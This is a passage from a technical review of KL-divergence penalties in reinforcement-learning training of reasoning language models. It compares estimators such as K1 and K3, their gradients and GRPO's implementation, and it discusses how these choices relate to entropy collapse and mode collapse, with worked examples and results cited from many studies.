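| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B base | average of five maths benchmarks | 0.001 | 53.37% to 53.97% |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | questions about space in video | 0.0001 | training collapsed |

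### How a small penalty can matter

In theory, a β of 0.001 barely limits accuracy, so it is odd that it should slow training visibly. A small calculation makes this more precise. Suppose the policy has a single adjustable quantity, the log-odds $s$ of giving a correct answer, which start at the reference model's value $s_0$. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, the slope of the penalized objective is

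$$\frac{dJ}{ds}=p(1-p)\,\bigl[1-\beta\,(s-s_0)\bigr].$$

The bracket shows how much the penalty weakens the push from the reward. Going from 1% to 99% correct raises the log-odds by 9.2, so at 99% the push is 0.9% weaker than it would be without the penalty when β = 0.001, 9% weaker when β = 0.01, and 37% weaker when β = 0.04. If becoming correct were the only change, a β of 0.001 would have too small an effect to notice.

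A real policy also changes in many other ways as it learns, such as adopting new phrasings, writing at a different length and developing habits that don't affect the score, and all of these changes add to the KL divergence. At the 0.01 nats per token assumed earlier, a 5,000-token response has a penalty of 0.05 at β = 0.001, which equals the average reward from five more correct answers in a hundred. GRPO's division by the standard deviation at least doubles the reward term in this comparison. The divergence tends to grow over training while the gains in accuracy shrink, so a penalty that was negligible at the start can become as large as the remaining improvement.

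This would fit He and colleagues' second stage. A penalized policy could still be as accurate, because the ideal policy gets the same accuracy with far less divergence. To get there, training would have to undo the irrelevant changes and keep the useful ones, though both depend on the same weights. In the Skywork experiment, the score stalled as the divergence shrank, which suggests that the two kinds of change were hard to separate there.

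The same reasoning suggests how a β of 0.0001 might prevent a collapse. If the policy drifts into text that always fails, the reward gives no direction for improvement. With β = 0, no other term in the objective leads the policy out, but with any positive β the penalty still pulls it toward the reference. Even a weak pull can have a large effect because nothing opposes it. This explanation of Liao and colleagues' result is a conjecture, and it predicts little benefit from the penalty wherever some responses keep succeeding.

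### What could explain the disagreement

The results don't show that removing the penalty consistently helps base models, which have to change a lot, more than models that already reason well. Removal helped both Hu and colleagues' base model and their fine-tuned Llama model. It also helped the Skywork and Kevin projects, which both began with models that already reasoned at length. Han and colleagues started from a base model and found almost no difference. Hu and colleagues come closest to testing whether the starting model explains the results, but their two experiments also differed in other ways, so the test is loose.

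The size of β doesn't explain why the results differ either. At 0.001, one score stalled, one training reward levelled off and one average hardly changed. The same β also isn't equally strong in every project. Han and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. In the earlier example of four correct responses in 16, this gives a correct response an advantage of 0.75 instead of 1.73. Relative to the reward, a β of 0.001 is therefore about 2.3 times as strong in their setup as in ordinary GRPO. This makes the disagreement harder to explain, because the penalty had the least effect in their project.

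Some studies have tested whether β matters within a single setup. Baronio and colleagues tried two values a factor of ten apart, and neither helped. The October 2025 study found a stabilizing effect only with strong regularization, while Liao and colleagues found one at a very low β. None of these studies shows why the useful value differs so much between setups. Projects can also differ in how they estimate the KL term from the sampled tokens.

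Length of training is a better candidate explanation, because the distance from a fixed reference usually grows with it. He and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since the harm appeared in a later stage. But the penalty also slowed learning in Kevin, where runs generally lasted 40 to 50 steps. Testing the explanation would require running both versions from the beginning and comparing them at several points. The Skywork experiment can't provide that test because both versions share a first stage.

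The tasks also differ: maths problems with exact answers, the measured speed of a program, a guessing game, and spatial questions about video. The projects differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task. A noisy or graded reward, or a model that handles images, could plausibly make training more fragile and a penalty more useful, but nobody in this group tested that. The Kevin project, which had a graded reward and unstable training, is a counterexample to the simplest version of this idea.

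The most promising explanation may be that a penalty helps less when a project already has other ways of keeping training stable. Such a project would take on the penalty's drawbacks for little benefit. Hu and colleagues used large batches and updated the policy only once on each, He and colleagues used the bonus for randomness, and Baronio and colleagues eventually capped the gradient.

In a separate set of runs on the 7B distilled model, all without a KL penalty, He and colleagues varied the number of updates on each batch of responses. With one update, the model improved steadily and scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 after 2,700 steps. With two or four, the policy's token choices quickly lost their randomness and test scores stopped improving consistently. Because more updates also meant smaller batches per update, they tested single updates on batches of those smaller sizes, and these runs stayed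 stable. So whether training without the penalty goes well depends on other settings. They didn't run the unstable versions with a penalty, so these experiments don't show whether it would have stabilized them.

The projects also measured different things. Baronio and colleagues compared training reward, He and colleagues compared scores on one exam, and Hu and colleagues compared averages over three benchmarks. A penalty could lower training reward and still preserve something that none of these metrics measures, such as the variety of responses or the general abilities a model had before RL. Hu and colleagues did test general knowledge, on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and their 32B model did better after RL than the base model. But they have no version trained with the penalty to compare it with.

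Finally, some of the disagreement may be chance. Hu, He and Baronio and their colleagues don't report repeating their KL comparisons with different random seeds, so we can't tell how far two runs with the same β would differ. He and colleagues scored AIME 2024 by averaging eight attempts at each of 30 problems. With 240 attempts, the sampling error can be as large as three percentage points, not counting differences between training runs. A collapse, or a divergence that falls almost to zero, is too large to dismiss as sampling noise, but a single run can't show how often either happens. The small gap that Han and colleagues found could easily change sign with another seed.

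## How the penalty is computed

Training code implements the KL penalty in several ways, which the comparisons so far do not distinguish. Some barely keep the policy near the reference model, and one can push it further away.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every response the policy could give. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so no computer can add them up. Training code estimates the sum from the responses it has already sampled. At each position it takes the sampled token and divides its probability under the reference model by its probability under the current policy. Call this ratio $u$. The two most common estimates for a single token are

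$$\mathrm{K1}=-\log u,\qquad \mathrm{K3}=u-1-\log u.$$

K1 follows directly from the definition of KL divergence. K3 comes from John Schulman's 2020 blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, in which he looked for estimates with less random variation. K3 adds $u-1$ to K1. Multiplying each token's policy probability by $u$ gives its reference probability, and the reference probabilities add up to 1, so $u$ averages 1 over tokens sampled from the policy. The added term therefore averages zero, which leaves the expected value unchanged, and it usually cancels some of the noise in K1.

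Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can come next. The reference model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%, and the policy now gives each 50%. If the policy samples A, then $u$ is 0.5, K1 is 0.693 and K3 is 0.193. If it samples B, then $u$ is 1.5, K1 is −0.405 and K3 is 0.095. Both estimates average 0.144 nats, which is the true divergence, but K3 varies much less. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* that K1 can be negative, although a KL divergence never is.

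### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, meaning how it changes as the weights change. A change in the weights affects both the log-ratio for each token and how often the policy samples that token. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, captures only the change in the log-ratio, because it works on tokens the policy has already sampled and can't differentiate through the random choice that produced them.

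For either estimate $k$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta].$$

Adding the estimate to the loss gives only the first term on the right. Subtracting it from the reward gives only the second, because RL multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log-probability.

The reference model's probabilities are fixed, so $\nabla \mathrm{K1}$ is just $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Its average is the sum of $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over all tokens, which equals the sum of $\nabla\pi_\theta$. The probabilities add to 1, so this sum is zero. Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference. The whole gradient is in the second term, so K1 belongs in the reward.

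With K3, the first term averages to the gradient of the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, in which the two distributions are swapped. This divergence is large when the policy gives low probability to text that the reference model would produce. K3 in the loss therefore gives the forward KL gradient at each token, and K3 in the reward adds the remainder, which is the intended gradient minus the forward KL gradient.

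The table applies these formulas to the two-token example. Each entry is the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of A. A positive number means that training pushes A's probability down, toward the reference model's 25%.

| Form of the penalty | Policy gives A 50% | Policy gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Intended (reverse KL) | 0.275 | 0.297 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.275 | 0.297 |
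| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.025 | −0.353 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.250 | 0.650 |

When the K3 estimate of the KL divergence is used as a penalty in the reward, its effect almost vanishes when the policy is near the reference. At 90%, the penalty has the wrong sign and pushes the policy further from the reference.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that K3 restrains the policy in the loss only by accident. They multiply the extra $u-1$ by a constant λ. The estimate of the divergence stays correct for any λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ times that of the forward KL. At λ = 0, the estimate is K1 and the restraint disappears. The restraint therefore comes entirely from a term Schulman added to reduce noise.

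Schulman's post also describes half the square of the log-ratio, which is a biased estimate of the divergence but gives the correct gradient at each token when placed in the loss. In an online note unrelated to the Dr. GRPO paper, Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that using it in the loss matches using K1 in the reward when the policy being trained produced the samples.

### The form GRPO uses

GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. Its gradient weights each sampled token by $1-u$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The correct weight is $-\log u$. If the policy gives a token 50% and the reference gives it 0.05%, the correct weight is 6.9, while K3's is just under 1 and would stay there however improbable the token was under the reference. K3 therefore only weakly penalizes text that is very unlikely under the reference. Its weight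 is much larger in magnitude when the policy gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the reference. If the reference gives a token 50% and the policy gives it 0.5%, $u$ is 100 and the weight is −99, but this weight applies only when the policy samples that token, which is rare.

A small β has a stronger effect with the forward KL than the earlier estimate suggested. In the earlier one-parameter model, where the policy goes from 1% to 99% correct, a β of 0.001 weakened the push from the reward by 0.9% at the end. With the forward KL, the slope of the objective becomes $p(1-p)-\beta(p-p_0)$, where $p$ and $p_0$ are the success rates of the policy and the reference model. At 99% correct, the same β weakens the push by 9.9%, and a β of 0.01 cancels 99% of it.

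The ideal policy changes as well. Tang and Munos give the optimum under a forward KL penalty as

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^*-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\lambda^*$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With 0/1 rewards and a small β, the share of wrong answers falls roughly in proportion to β, whereas under the intended penalty it falls exponentially in 1/β. For a reference model that succeeds 1% of the time, DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 gives an ideal success rate of 96.0% with the forward KL and practically 100% with the reverse KL. These figures treat a whole response as a single choice, so they only indicate how GRPO's token-by-token version behaves.

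That version doesn't match any divergence between whole responses. A forward KL over responses would average over text from the reference model, but GRPO compares next-token probabilities after text generated by the current policy. It also leaves out how choosing one token affects the divergence at later ones. In an online post about GRPO, Zang argues that a penalty in the loss should use the KL over the entire vocabulary at each position. This avoids the sampling problem for the next token but still leaves out the effect on later tokens, which K1 in the reward includes.

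Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with β = 0.001. Putting K3 in the loss gave about the same reward, for a given distance from the reference model, as using a correct token-level gradient. They suggest that the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal while the two models are close, but might differ more in long RL runs.

They also tested models that start far apart, by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. Putting K3 in the loss reduced the reverse KL only a little. The correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and gradients that included later tokens reduced it faster. The experiment had no reward, so it shows how well each form pulls a distant policy back toward the reference, but not how that affects a reasoning model's accuracy.

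### A comparison of four configurations

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of computing the penalty, using either K1 or K3 and placing it in either the reward or the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, and used the starting model as the reference throughout. They sampled five responses per prompt, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

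Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss. K1 in the loss was unstable at some β values for Qwen and at three of the four for Llama. In theory, it should behave like training without a penalty, and in the stable runs it did. Shah and colleagues suggest that its zero-average noise caused the instability. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β for both models, which they attribute to bias and variance. The sign reversal in the two-token example shows how bias alone could cause collapse, because once the policy has moved far enough, the penalty rewards it for moving further.

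They then compared the two stable configurations on other tests, averaging results over 32 attempts per question and three random seeds. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored 6.21% higher on two maths benchmarks and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. These are relative gains, so a 6.21% gain on a score of 50% would be about three percentage points. For Llama, the gain was larger on maths (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). K1 in the reward scored higher with both models, but the results don't support a general claim that it helps most outside the training domain.

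Shah and colleagues credit the unbiased gradient. Their runs with the penalty in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient for either estimate, also beat K3 in the loss. But the same β gives a different penalty strength in each form. When the policy gives A 90% in the two-token example, K3 in the loss pulls more than twice as hard as K1 in the reward. Higher β lowered the scores of both stable configurations, and 0.05 was the lowest value tested in these runs, so K3 in the loss might have matched the others at a smaller β. Their measurements of entropy and forward KL didn't explain the gap either.

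The β values are also large for reasoning models. The smallest is 50 times DeepSeek-R1's 0.001, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much the choice matters at the strengths most of these recipes use.

When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did better than those with one (β = 0.1), even when the penalty's gradient was correct.

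The result was different when the sampling policy lagged well behind the current one. Large training systems often allow this lag because generating responses while updating the weights keeps the hardware busy. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with β = 0.005 and three amounts of lag. Training was unstable without a penalty, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept it stable. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on MATH. None of the four forms has an unbiased gradient in this setting, so the stabilizing effect doesn't seem to require one.

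### The missing importance weight

Lag causes another problem for GRPO's penalty. The KL divergence is an average over tokens from the current policy, but the tokens in the batch come from the sampling policy. To correct for this, each token needs an importance weight $w$, the same ratio ρ that appears in GRPO's clipped reward term. If the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 40% and the current policy gives it 50%, the token should count 1.25 times. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) that GRPO's KL term omits this weight.

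One might think the weight is irrelevant when the policy takes a single update per batch, as in DeepSeekMath, since every weight is then exactly 1. But the weight also depends on the policy being trained, so it has a gradient of its own:

$$\nabla(w\,\mathrm{K3})=w\,\bigl(\nabla \mathrm{K3}+\mathrm{K3}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\bigr).$$

At $w=1$ the bracket contains both terms of the full gradient. In the two-token example, 0.250 and 0.025 add up to the intended 0.275. Including the weight in the loss therefore also corrects the bias toward the forward KL, provided the code differentiates the weight instead of treating it as a constant. The correction applies token by token, so it still omits the effect on later tokens.

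Zhang, Liu and colleagues developed a family of methods called Regularized Policy Gradient that use the correct weights. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with β = 0.0001 and compared their methods with GRPO and with DAPO, which has no penalty. They report gains of up to six points over DAPO on AIME. In the runs with the longest responses, one reverse KL version finished at 50.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO.

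This isn't evidence that the missing weight hurt GRPO that much, because the new methods also changed the clipping, used DAPO's prompt filtering, and measured the penalty from a recent checkpoint that they kept updating. No reported run adds only the weight to GRPO. The corrected methods didn't always do better, either. On AIME 2024, another reverse KL version finished at 45.4%, nine points below DAPO, while the best final score, 59.4%, came from a version with a forward KL penalty. If the KL direction were the main problem with GRPO's penalty, the reverse KL versions should have done better more consistently.

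### Earlier verdicts on the penalty

The flaws in GRPO's penalty weaken some of the earlier evidence against KL penalties. The Skywork-OR1 and Kevin projects both tested a penalty in the loss. If they used K3 without the importance weight, as GRPO usually does, their results are about a token-level forward KL, which can pull much harder on a distant policy than the intended penalty at the same β. That could partly explain why a β of 0.001 pulled the Skywork policy back toward its reference. The explanation is less convincing for Kevin, because its runs were short and the policy had less time to move away.

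The implementation can't explain all of the evidence, however. Open-Reasoner-Zero also did better without a penalty when the penalty was placed in the reward, which gives a correct gradient with K1, the usual estimate in RLHF. In Shah and colleagues' runs, a correct gradient reduced the loss in scores from the penalty, but stronger penalties still lowered scores and the code model did best with none. A better implementation therefore probably wouldn't overturn the finding that a fixed reference tends to lower accuracy somewhat when the sampling policy is up to date. The size of that loss is much less certain, because most of the earlier tests didn't use a better implementation.

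## Entropy collapse and whether the penalty prevents it

Even if a fixed reference lowers accuracy somewhat, a developer might accept the loss to keep the policy exploring. RL can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, so a policy that writes nearly the same response every time has little left to learn from. Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents this state or hinders exploration.

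### What entropy measures

Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$.

Suppose the next word in a maths solution has a 70% chance of being "factor" and a 10% chance each of being "expand", "substitute" or "guess". The entropy is 0.94 nats. Four equally likely words would give 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options, and a single certain word would give 0. If training raises "factor" to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats.

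A policy's entropy is the entropy of its next-token distribution, averaged over all positions in its sampled responses. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported an entropy of about 0.37 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RL, equivalent to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 88% and 12%. After GRPO training with four updates per batch, it was 0.018 nats, equivalent to probabilities of 99.7% and 0.3%.

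Some fall in entropy is expected as a model learns. In Dymetman's five-response example, the reference model has 1.57 nats of entropy over responses and the filtered model has 1.05, only because the filtered model no longer gives wrong answers. Entropy collapse means a sharp fall well beyond this, usually early in training.

Token entropy also doesn't measure how many methods a policy uses, since a policy can vary its wording and use the same method every time. Cheng and colleagues looked at methods directly, using a language model to label the reasoning strategy in 16 responses to each of 240 questions, before and after RL on maths problems. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear among the 16 from the original model, although a larger sample from the original model might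 have contained some of these. Token entropy and variety of methods usually move together, though. Jin and colleagues found that lower token entropy went with less varied responses.

### How rewarding winners narrows the samples

In the four-word example, if "factor" and "expand" each lead to a correct answer half the time and the other two words always fail, the average reward is 0.4. In a simple softmax policy with one adjustable score per word, the expected update to each score is the word's probability times the gap between its average reward and the overall average. The score for "factor" rises by 0.07 units and "expand" by 0.01, though both work equally well. "Factor" was already seven times as likely, and the update widens its lead, so the next batch contains more of it and the cycle repeats.

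Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, worked out when a single update raises or lowers entropy. In their approximation, the effect of rewarding a sampled token with probability $p$ is proportional to

$$-p(1-p)\,(\log p+H).$$

This is negative when $p$ is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.39 in the example. So rewarding "factor" lowers entropy, and rewarding any of the rarer words raises it. Penalizing a token has the opposite effect of rewarding it. A policy stays random only if training regularly rewards rare tokens and penalizes common ones, and RL on a model that is already fairly good mostly does the reverse.

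When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens from responses that scored at or above their group's average, entropy fell to 0.015 nats. When they trained only on tokens from responses at or below the average, entropy rose to 0.88 nats.

The loop ends when all the responses in a group get the same score, so the reward no longer moves the policy. This does little harm on problems the policy has mastered, but it does damage on hard ones. If the policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a success that RL can reinforce. If narrowing cuts the success rate to one in ten thousand, only 0.16% of groups do. The reward can't restore a method the policy no longer samples. DAPO discards prompts whose responses all get the same score, which keeps them from diluting the batch but doesn't bring the method back.

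### Two views of the penalty

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) attributes poor exploration to the penalty. It argues that reverse KL keeps the policy where the base model already puts most of its probability, so RL never finds good solutions outside that region. Hao and colleagues leave the penalty out of their analysis for a similar reason, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero and others for better performance and broader exploration without it.

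The argument is weaker at the small β values that reasoning recipes use, where the penalty hardly discourages the policy from adopting even a very rare correct response. The hard part is sampling that response, and removing the penalty does not push the policy toward unfamiliar text. The penalty is a bigger obstacle when β is large or the policy has already moved far from the reference.

At NVIDIA, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model already fine-tuned on R1's outputs, on maths, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. To study entropy collapse they compared four versions of GRPO:

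- With no KL penalty and no entropy bonus, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low.
- With a KL penalty at β = 0.0001, the collapse was milder.
- DAPO's looser upper clipping limit also reduced it.
- So did an adaptive entropy bonus, like the one in Skywork-OR1, which adds a reward for randomness only when entropy falls below a target.

The NVIDIA team found the adaptive bonus the most flexible, but it needs a well-chosen target. They considered the penalty and the looser clipping more robust, and used both in their final recipe. They found that sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities during generation, only delayed the decline in entropy.

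They plot the four runs without stating final values. Elsewhere they call the penalty a "stronger and more stable solution" than looser clipping and higher temperature, but in describing the comparison they say only that all three methods helped "to varying degrees". The comparison is good evidence that a small penalty can slow entropy collapse in a plain GRPO setup, but weak evidence that it does so better than the alternatives.

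*Scaling Up RL* explains the disagreement by arguing that removing the penalty suits base models, which haven't had any supervised fine-tuning, while a model that already writes coherent reasoning, like NVIDIA's, still benefits from staying close to its starting point. This is plausible, since much of the variety in a base model's output is text nobody would want to preserve. But the paper's comparison includes no base model, and one of the four projects it cites for dropping the penalty, Skywork-OR1, started from distilled models much like NVIDIA's own.

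The penalty's effect on entropy may depend more on a run's other safeguards than on its starting model. Skywork-OR1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero both had other safeguards. NVIDIA's standard setup made four updates per batch, and the version that collapsed had no other protection, so a penalty had more entropy loss to prevent.

### Distance is not randomness

The two sides are also partly talking about different quantities. The penalty measures how far the policy is from the reference, while entropy measures how random the policy is. The table uses the four-word example as the reference and compares several policies with it.

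| Policy | Probabilities (%) | Entropy (nats) | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Narrow and close | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Fully random | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.39 | 0.43 |
| Random and far | 1, 33, 33, 33 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Narrow and far | 1, 97, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 2.12 |

The policy that has almost collapsed onto "factor" has a smaller penalty than the fully random policy, and less than a quarter of the penalty of the policy that has switched to exploring the other three words. So the penalty can discourage outputs the reference model rarely produces, while also keeping the policy from losing the randomness it started with.

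An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the relationship exact:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a).$$

The KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a reward for choosing tokens that are likely under the reference model, and the reward can work against the bonus. The penalty pushes entropy up where the reference is random and the policy has become more certain, but pushes it down where the reference is nearly certain and the policy has become more random. It therefore preserves entropy only to the extent that the reference has entropy itself.

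This doesn't explain how a β as small as 0.0001 could have a visible effect, but the form of the penalty may be part of the answer. NVIDIA used K3 in the loss, which gives a forward KL gradient. This gradient is much stronger than that of the intended reverse KL on tokens that the policy has almost dropped. Suppose the policy in the example has reached 99.7% for "factor" and 0.1% for each other word. The forward KL then pushes up the score of each other word about 20 times as hard as the reverse KL does. At β = 0.0001, by this simplified calculation, the forward KL could keep one of these words from declining further even if choosing it lowered the expected reward by 0.01, compared with about 0.0005 for the reverse KL. Many alternative wordings probably change the expected reward by less than either amount. In training, though, the forward KL's push is very noisy, because the policy rarely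 samples these words.

### What the penalized optimum looks like

Even a perfectly optimized penalty may not give a diverse policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper published at ICLR 2026, argue that the objective itself is at fault. Mode collapse here means that the policy concentrates on one of several good solutions. Their argument starts from the closed-form optimum, which fixes the relative probability of any two responses $a$ and $b$:

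$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

A small β turns a small difference in reward into a very large difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a response that scores 0.01 higher than another gets its relative probability multiplied by about 22,000, so the ideal policy in effect produces a single solution. An entropy bonus has the same problem because it is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

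If two responses get equal rewards, as they often do with a verifier, their relative probability stays the same as in the reference model, as it does in the filtered model. A correct method that was a thousand times rarer than another correct method stays a thousand times rarer, whatever the value of β.

How much this amounts to collapse depends on the reward. A graded reward with no upper limit, such as the speedup in the Kevin project, leads the optimal policy toward a single best answer. With 0/1 rewards, the optimal policy is no narrower than the reference model's distribution over correct answers, so any concentration was already in the reference model. NVIDIA's reward for code, the fraction of tests a program passes, falls between these cases. The optimal policy drops every program that fails a test but keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among those that pass every test.

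*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* is more optimistic about the same formula. If the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimum, and the paper concludes that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". No probability reaches zero, but an action whose probability has been divided by 22,000 will almost never appear in a training run that samples 16 responses per prompt.

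To fix the problem, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, adds a small bonus to correct responses that are rare under the reference, so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. From the ratio above, the bonus must equal β times the logarithm of how many times rarer the response is. At β = 0.001, a response a thousand times rarer needs a bonus of only 0.007. They report more varied solutions with no loss in quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. *SAGE* (2026) instead reshapes the reference with a guide function, and reports higher accuracy on a single attempt and a higher chance of solving a problem within several attempts.

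Other researchers think a different divergence would help. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, note that RL often improves accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the chance that any of several attempts succeeds, and argue that the field has neglected alternatives to the reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the problem to reverse KL minimization, which reinforces the first good solution that training finds. Its method builds a target distribution over the sampled responses in each group and moves the policy toward it using an approximation of the forward KL.

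GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that using the forward KL as the penalty cures collapse. Tang and Munos's formula for the forward KL optimum supports them, because there too, two responses with the same reward keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference model. The proposal in *Beyond Mode Collapse* is compatible with this because it instead uses the forward KL to measure the distance to a target that already contains several solutions. A policy too limited to match that target exactly will tend to cover all the solutions under the forward KL and to pick one of them under the reverse KL.

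None of this shows that dropping the penalty would give more variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward one answer to the goal of maximizing average reward. It argues that KL regularization only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If two outcomes each earn a reward of 1 and the policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, their scaled rewards are about 1.1 and 10, which favours the less likely one. The penalty then only has to keep the policy near its reference, not prevent collapse.

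The October 2026 analysis by Cheng and colleagues supports a penalty more directly, because in their model, training without any KL term collapses onto the most likely strategies. Dymetman's example shows how both views can hold. An even split among the three correct responses, which GX-Chen and colleagues want, has 1.10 nats of entropy. The policy approached as the penalty shrinks to zero has 1.05 nats, and a policy that collapses onto the most likely correct response has none. The penalty falls slightly short of an even split here, and it would fall much further short with a more lopsided reference model.

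Cheng and colleagues state the result for training without the KL penalty in one sentence, and their theorems cover only the vanishing penalty. Their count of reasoning strategies compares a model before and after RL, so it doesn't show what the penalty contributed.

### Other controls on entropy

Entropy also depends on settings unrelated to a reference model. Jin and colleagues varied several of them while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 maths problems. The table shows the accuracy of a single attempt and the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts, both averaged over five maths benchmarks.

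| Training setup | Entropy (nats) | Single-attempt accuracy (%) | Solved within 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | about 0.37 | 20.40 | 68.35 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.12 | 74.39 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 44.99 | 71.26 |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 43.96 | 73.80 |
| Lower clipping limit raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.90 | 67.78 |
| Lower clipping limit cut to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.22 | 69.37 |
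| No clipping | 0.067 | 44.95 | 71.97 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.35 | 73.75 |

Raising the upper clipping limit, as *DAPO* does, had the largest effect on entropy, increasing it above its level before training. Hao and colleagues explain that clipping mostly affects tokens that were improbable under the sampling policy, because their ratios change most easily. In *DAPO*, the clipped tokens had an average probability below 0.2. The usual upper limit therefore blocks many updates that would raise entropy by rewarding rare tokens, and a higher limit allows them. Loosening the lower limit has the opposite effect, because it allows larger cuts to the probability of tokens that are already rare.

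More updates per batch made entropy change faster in whichever direction it was already going. With the usual clipping limits, going from one update to four cut entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 nats. With the higher upper limit, extra updates made entropy rise faster. The extra updates also raised the training reward, but the gain on the maths benchmarks stayed below one point.

Less varied training data lowered entropy too. Jin and colleagues trained models on subsets of different sizes, chosen either at random or by a clustering method meant to give less varied sets. Smaller subsets gave lower entropy, and at all but one size the clustered subsets gave lower entropy than the random ones. A model trained on only 616 problems still scored about as well as one trained on all of them.

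This weak link between entropy and accuracy appears throughout the table. Entropy after RL varies by a factor of more than 30, while single-attempt accuracy stays between 42% and 46%. The chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts depends more visibly on entropy, but that relationship isn't simple either. The run with the lowest entropy had the worst result on this measure. Similarly, when NVIDIA tightened the lower clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.1, entropy rose but learning did not improve.

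Gains in accuracy don't have to come at the expense of entropy, although RL is often described as trading entropy for reward until the entropy runs out and the model stops improving. With the adaptive bonus, Jin and colleagues' model kept improving on AIME 2024 while its entropy hovered around the level it had before training. It finished at 33.96%, against 31.41% for ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark outside the training domain, single-attempt accuracy tended to be higher when entropy was lower, with a correlation of −0.89 during training. Jin and colleagues conclude that the relationship depends on the task and on the measure. They also found that models with less entropy were more overconfident and had a smaller gap between the probabilities they gave to right and wrong responses.

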